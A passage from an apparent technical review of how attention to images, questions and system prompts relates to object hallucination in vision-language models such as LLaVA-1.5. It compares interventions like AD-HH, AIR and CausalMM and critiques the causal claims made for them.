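| NaturalBench | 60.2 | 62.5 | 65.6 | 67.5 |
| SugarCrepe | 57.5 | 59.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
| Winoground | 53.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 58.4 |
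| MME | 79.0 | 78.2 | 66.4 | 61.3 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison because both transfers move the same amount of attention. Less attention can be moved from the question than from the system prompt, so "question to image" is a weaker intervention. Moving attention from the system prompt to the question gave the best result on four benchmarks and tied on BEAF, but it did the most harm on MME.

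Removing attention to the system prompt without redistributing it left accuracy on HallusionBench almost unchanged at 45.7%, so the benefit of redistribution came from strengthening the other inputs. PAI, which boosts attention to the image, left accuracy at 45.6%.

LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 90% of the HallusionBench questions, although "yes" was correct for only 42%. After the transfer from system prompt to question, it answered "yes" to 39%. These figures and the accuracies imply that its rate of "yes" answers fell from 88% to 34% on questions whose correct answer was "no", and from 92% to 47% on questions whose correct answer was "yes". The gap between the two rates grew from 4 to 13 points, so the model became somewhat better at telling the two kinds of question apart, but the larger change was a general shift towards "no".

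A shift towards "no" could also explain the result on MME. The unmodified model said "yes" to only 42% of the questions, although the correct answer was "yes" for half of them. When Chan and colleagues divided the system prompt's attention between the image and the question in proportion to their existing shares, the share of "yes" answers fell to 29% and accuracy fell from 79.0% to 72.8%. On POPE, the same intervention helped with adversarial questions, where the model had said "yes" too often, but lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 88.7% on random questions, where it had not.

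The effect of this intervention also depended on the answer format. On NaturalBench, it raised accuracy by 5.8 points when the options were "yes" and "no", but by only 0.4 points when they were "A" and "B". In another test, the model was shown a pizza topped with strawberries and asked whether the scene was normal. The intervention changed its answer from "yes" to "no", but its explanations before and after both described the topping as unusual, so the model evidently already had the relevant information.

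Chan and colleagues propose a different explanation, that attention to the system prompt encourages the model to use a coarse representation of the whole input, which is enough to recognise a landmark but not to notice an altered detail. As they expected, the hidden states of image and text became less similar on every benchmark after the intervention, but this does not rule out a general shift towards answering "no". A simple control would be to lower the score of "yes" by a constant and see how much of the improvement this reproduces.

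The finding is also limited to certain models and a certain task. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which has the same kind of language model, behaved similarly. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the proportional version did not help consistently, although moving attention only to the image or only to the question still raised accuracy on HallusionBench by about ten points. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the proportional version changed accuracy by less than half a percent on every benchmark.

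Chan and colleagues did not measure hallucinated objects in captions. Captioning may depend on different layers from the task they tested, since Jiang and colleagues found that boosting image attention in the last five layers of LLaVA-1.5 had no clear effect on captions.

### Image content that arrives through text

In LLaVA-1.5, the question comes after the image, so the question tokens already contain information from the image by layer 25. Moving attention to the question may therefore give the model more image content even though direct attention to the image stays the same.

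Suppose a new word puts 5% of its attention on the image and 40% on the question, and the question's tokens put 50% of theirs on the image in an earlier layer. The word's indirect attention to the image, through the question, is then 40% × 50% = 20%, four times its direct attention. This estimate is crude because it ignores what the vectors contain.

Attention knockout tests for causation by blocking chosen attention connections while the rest of the model runs as usual. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) applied it to InternVL2-76B, a much larger model than LLaVA-1.5. They stopped the generated words from attending to the image but let the prompt's tokens do so, so the model could use the image only through what the prompt's tokens had stored.

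The resulting captions matched the model's original ones with an F1 of 0.4, where 1 means they named the same objects. When Kaduri and colleagues cut the prompt off from the image, F1 fell to 0. They conclude that the tokens of a request such as "describe the image" store global information about the image.

An F1 of 0.4 also means that much was lost, so the indirect route does not replace direct attention. The score compares the output with the model's own original caption, not with the objects in the photograph, so it isn't a hallucination rate. If the original caption contained an invented object, repeating it would raise the score. Checking the objects against annotations would show whether blocking direct attention makes the model invent more objects or only mention fewer.

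*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of blocking on visual question answering to find the layers where image and text information combine. In captioning, image information can also reach a new word through the words already written. Sammani and Deligiannis found that deleting the image late in an answer often did little harm, which suggests that new words don't always need direct attention to the image. *AdaIAT* (2026) tries to reduce hallucination by increasing attention to the generated text.

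Low image attention therefore does not prove that the model guessed without using the image. The grey-image test is more direct, because it removes the picture from both routes. But the caption still contains information from the original photograph, so the model may predict a correct word even without the picture.

### Heads that favour the text

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, looked for the parts of LLaVA-1.5-7B that make hallucinated words more likely. They set the output of one component at a time to zero and measured the drop in probability of each object word in captions of 1,500 COCO images. Attention modules affected the probability of hallucinated words more than feed-forward modules did.

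They then scored each of the model's 1,024 heads:

$$I_h = \text{average}\,\Delta P_h(\text{hallucinated words}) - \text{average}\,\Delta P_h(\text{real words})$$

Here $\Delta P_h$ is the word's probability with head *h* minus its probability without that head. If removing a head lowers the probability of hallucinated words by 0.010 on average and that of real ones by 0.002, its score is 0.008. Subtracting the effect on real words matters because some heads raise the probability of object words in general. When Yang and colleagues selected heads by their effect on hallucinated words alone, their method reduced CHAIR_S only to 41.8%, compared with 29.6% when they selected heads by the difference.

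The 20 highest-scoring heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. They gave text 4.75 times as much attention as the image, while the 20 lowest-scoring heads gave it 1.35 times as much. But not every head that attends mostly to text contributes to hallucination. Head 4 in layer 31, for example, had no effect on it, perhaps because this head helps keep the language fluent.

The next experiment comes closest to separating the effect of too much attention to text from that of too little attention to the image. On 500 COCO images, Yang and colleagues multiplied the text attention weights of the high-scoring heads by factors between 1 and 0, and hallucination fell. Multiplying the image attention weights by up to 3.5 did not reduce it. Yang and colleagues did not rescale the weights to sum to 1, so reducing the text weights did not automatically increase the image weights. Reducing text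 attention in random heads was much less effective.

This fits a language habit better than a lack of image attention, at least in these heads. However, the two changes were not equally strong. Text starts with 4.75 times as much attention as the image, so multiplying the image weights by 3.5 still leaves text with about 1.4 times as much, whereas multiplying the text weights by zero removes the text completely. Yang and colleagues suggest that extra image attention cannot cancel some of what text adds, because text vectors contain directions that no combination of image vectors can reproduce.

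Their method AD-HH sets a head's text weights to zero only when their total exceeds a threshold (40% for LLaVA-1.5). It lowered CHAIR_S from 51.8% to 29.6% and CHAIR_I from 13.3% to 8.0%. Human raters gave the captions 3.87 out of 5 for avoiding hallucination, up from 3.25, and 3.85 for quality, down from 3.99. The side effects are uncertain, because Yang and colleagues report that the score on the broad MM-Vet test rose from 31.4 to 34.3, while Sun and colleagues found that it fell when they used a threshold of 50%.

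Training gave a similar result. Fine-tuning 30 high-scoring heads, with a penalty on their text attention, reduced CHAIR_S to 35.0%. Fine-tuning 30 random heads raised it to 54.4%, and fine-tuning the whole model to 56.3%.

AD-HH also reduced hallucination in newer and larger models, but by less. CHAIR_S fell from 28.4% to 22.6% on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and from 23.2% to 20.4% on LLaVA-1.6-34B. High-scoring heads were rarer in larger LLaVA models, at 4.1% of all heads in the 7B model and 0.3% in the 34B one. The models also differ in their language models and training, so size may not explain the difference.

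Sun and colleagues, who developed AIR, selected heads in nearly the same way but divided the difference by the spread of the effects, which favours heads with a consistent influence. AIR reduces text weights and increases image weights at the same time, so we can't tell from its main result which change matters. In a separate test, hallucination fell as they raised the image factor to 3.5. Above 12.5 the results were clearly worse, and above 17.5 the model produced repetitive text. They probably ran this test with text attention already cut to a tenth. If so, more image attention may help only once text attention has been reduced.

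The supplement by Sun and colleagues extends AIR to newer models. CHAIR_S fell from 38.0% to 29.3% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 32.9% to 25.1% on InternVL3.5-8B. But CHAIR_I fell only slightly, from 9.4% to 8.8% and from 9.0% to 8.3%, respectively. The captions may simply have named fewer objects, and the supplement gives no recall figures for these models.

In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) ranked heads by how much their image attention dropped around hallucinated words, then removed the candidates one by one to see which affected the probability of those words. They kept 32 heads. A small trained adapter and an adjustment during generation, both limited to these heads, lowered CHAIR_S from 37.0% to 23.0% on 400 images. A drop in image attention can therefore help researchers find influential heads, but the removal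 test was still needed to confirm their influence.

Removing a head can show that its output affects the word, but not that its low image attention is the reason. The scores used by Yang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues also compare hallucinated and real words without matching them by position in the caption. A head that becomes more important as the caption grows could therefore score highly only because hallucinated words come late.

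### Are these heads inherited from the language model?

Developers usually build a vision-language model by adding image input to an existing language model. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, is based on Vicuna-7B, which handles only text. Sun and colleagues propose that the hallucination-prone heads still behave as they did in Vicuna.

To test this, they gave both models the same text, replacing the image with a placeholder for Vicuna, and compared how the output tokens attended to one another. The two models' attention patterns had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 for the 20 hallucination-prone heads and 0.69 for the 20 least prone. Yang and colleagues had found the same pattern earlier, with 0.84 for the highest-scoring head and 0.63 for the lowest. Comparing MiniGPT-4 with Llama-2-7B gave 0.93 and 0.59.

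Yang and colleagues also repeated LLaVA's training on images and instructions, tracking the heads throughout. The attention of the three highest-scoring heads changed more slowly than that of the three lowest-scoring ones. This supports inheritance more directly than a comparison of finished models does.

Neither result shows that inheritance causes hallucination, and Sun and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis. A head that attends mainly to text would probably change less when the model learns to use images, whether or not it promotes errors. Comparing the harmful heads with equally text-focused harmless ones, such as head 4 in layer 31, would test whether inheritance is linked to hallucination or only to attention to text. If both groups resembled Vicuna equally, inheritance would explain why heads favour text, but not why only some of them cause hallucinations.

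The paper describes a "strong causal correlation" between uneven attention and hallucination in its abstract, but only a correlation in its conclusion. The weaker claim fits one of its main observations, that hallucinated words tend to appear within 15 tokens after a token that receives far more attention than its information seems to justify. As with OPERA's summary tokens, this observation means little unless we know how many real objects are mentioned in the same window.

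### A causal graph for attention

In *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) present their causal assumptions as a graph in which each arrow stands for a direct influence. Their method, CausalMM, treats the learned biases of the vision encoder and the language model as confounders. For example, the language model's biases influence both its attention and its output.

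The usual remedy for a confounder is back-door adjustment, which compares cases that have the same value of the confounder and averages the results. Zhou and colleagues combine this idea with direct changes to attention. They replace the model's attention with random, uniform or reversed weights, and in the vision encoder also with shuffled ones. Then they run the model again and, much as PAI does with its run without the image, exaggerate the difference between the two predictions:

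$$\text{new score} = \ell + \gamma\,(\ell - \ell_{\text{changed}})$$

Here $\ell$ is a word's ordinary logit and $\ell_{\text{changed}}$ is its logit after the attention is replaced. This favours words whose logits fall when the attention is replaced.

CausalMM improved results on three versions of POPE by an average of 5.37% on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. This shows that the contrast can be useful, but not that low image attention causes hallucination. Zhou and colleagues use "visual attention" to mean attention inside the vision encoder, which happens before the language model has any image tokens to attend to. In the language model, they replace the whole attention pattern, which does not necessarily lower attention to the image. With 576 image tokens and 150 text tokens, for example, uniform weights would put 79% of the attention on the image.

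The graph also has no arrow from the image tokens to the language model's attention, although attention scores depend partly on those tokens. It has no arrow from image tokens to text tokens, so it omits the indirect route that Kaduri and colleagues found. It also leaves out position in the caption.

Treating the model's habits as a confounder has another problem. In a trained model, the weights that store these habits are the same for every word, so they cannot by themselves explain why one word has less image attention than another. And if researchers set the attention themselves, its usual causes no longer determine it, so there is no confounding to adjust for. The causal evidence then comes from the intervention, and the back-door formula adds little.

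*Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* instead treats attention to the image and attention to text as mediators, steps through which the input affects the output. It adjusts both together, on the grounds that they interact. This approach fits the experiments on text-heavy heads better, but treating attention as a mediator does not show how much it contributes to an error.

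### Attention as explanation

Researchers had a similar debate earlier about text models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered to a prediction. They also found that very different weights could produce almost the same output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what one expects of an explanation. Finding alternative weights for one input at a time does not show that a trained model would use them. They trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention, and the original weights were more useful to a simpler model than the new ones. Weights can therefore contain information about a task even if other weights would produce the same answer.

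Both papers studied older recurrent networks, most of them with a single attention layer. In a vision-language model with dozens of layers, a token's attention weight can be an even worse measure of its effect on the output. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* therefore splits each head's output into an image part and a text part and uses gradients to estimate how much each part supports the chosen word. It finds that text can determine the word even when the image receives attention.
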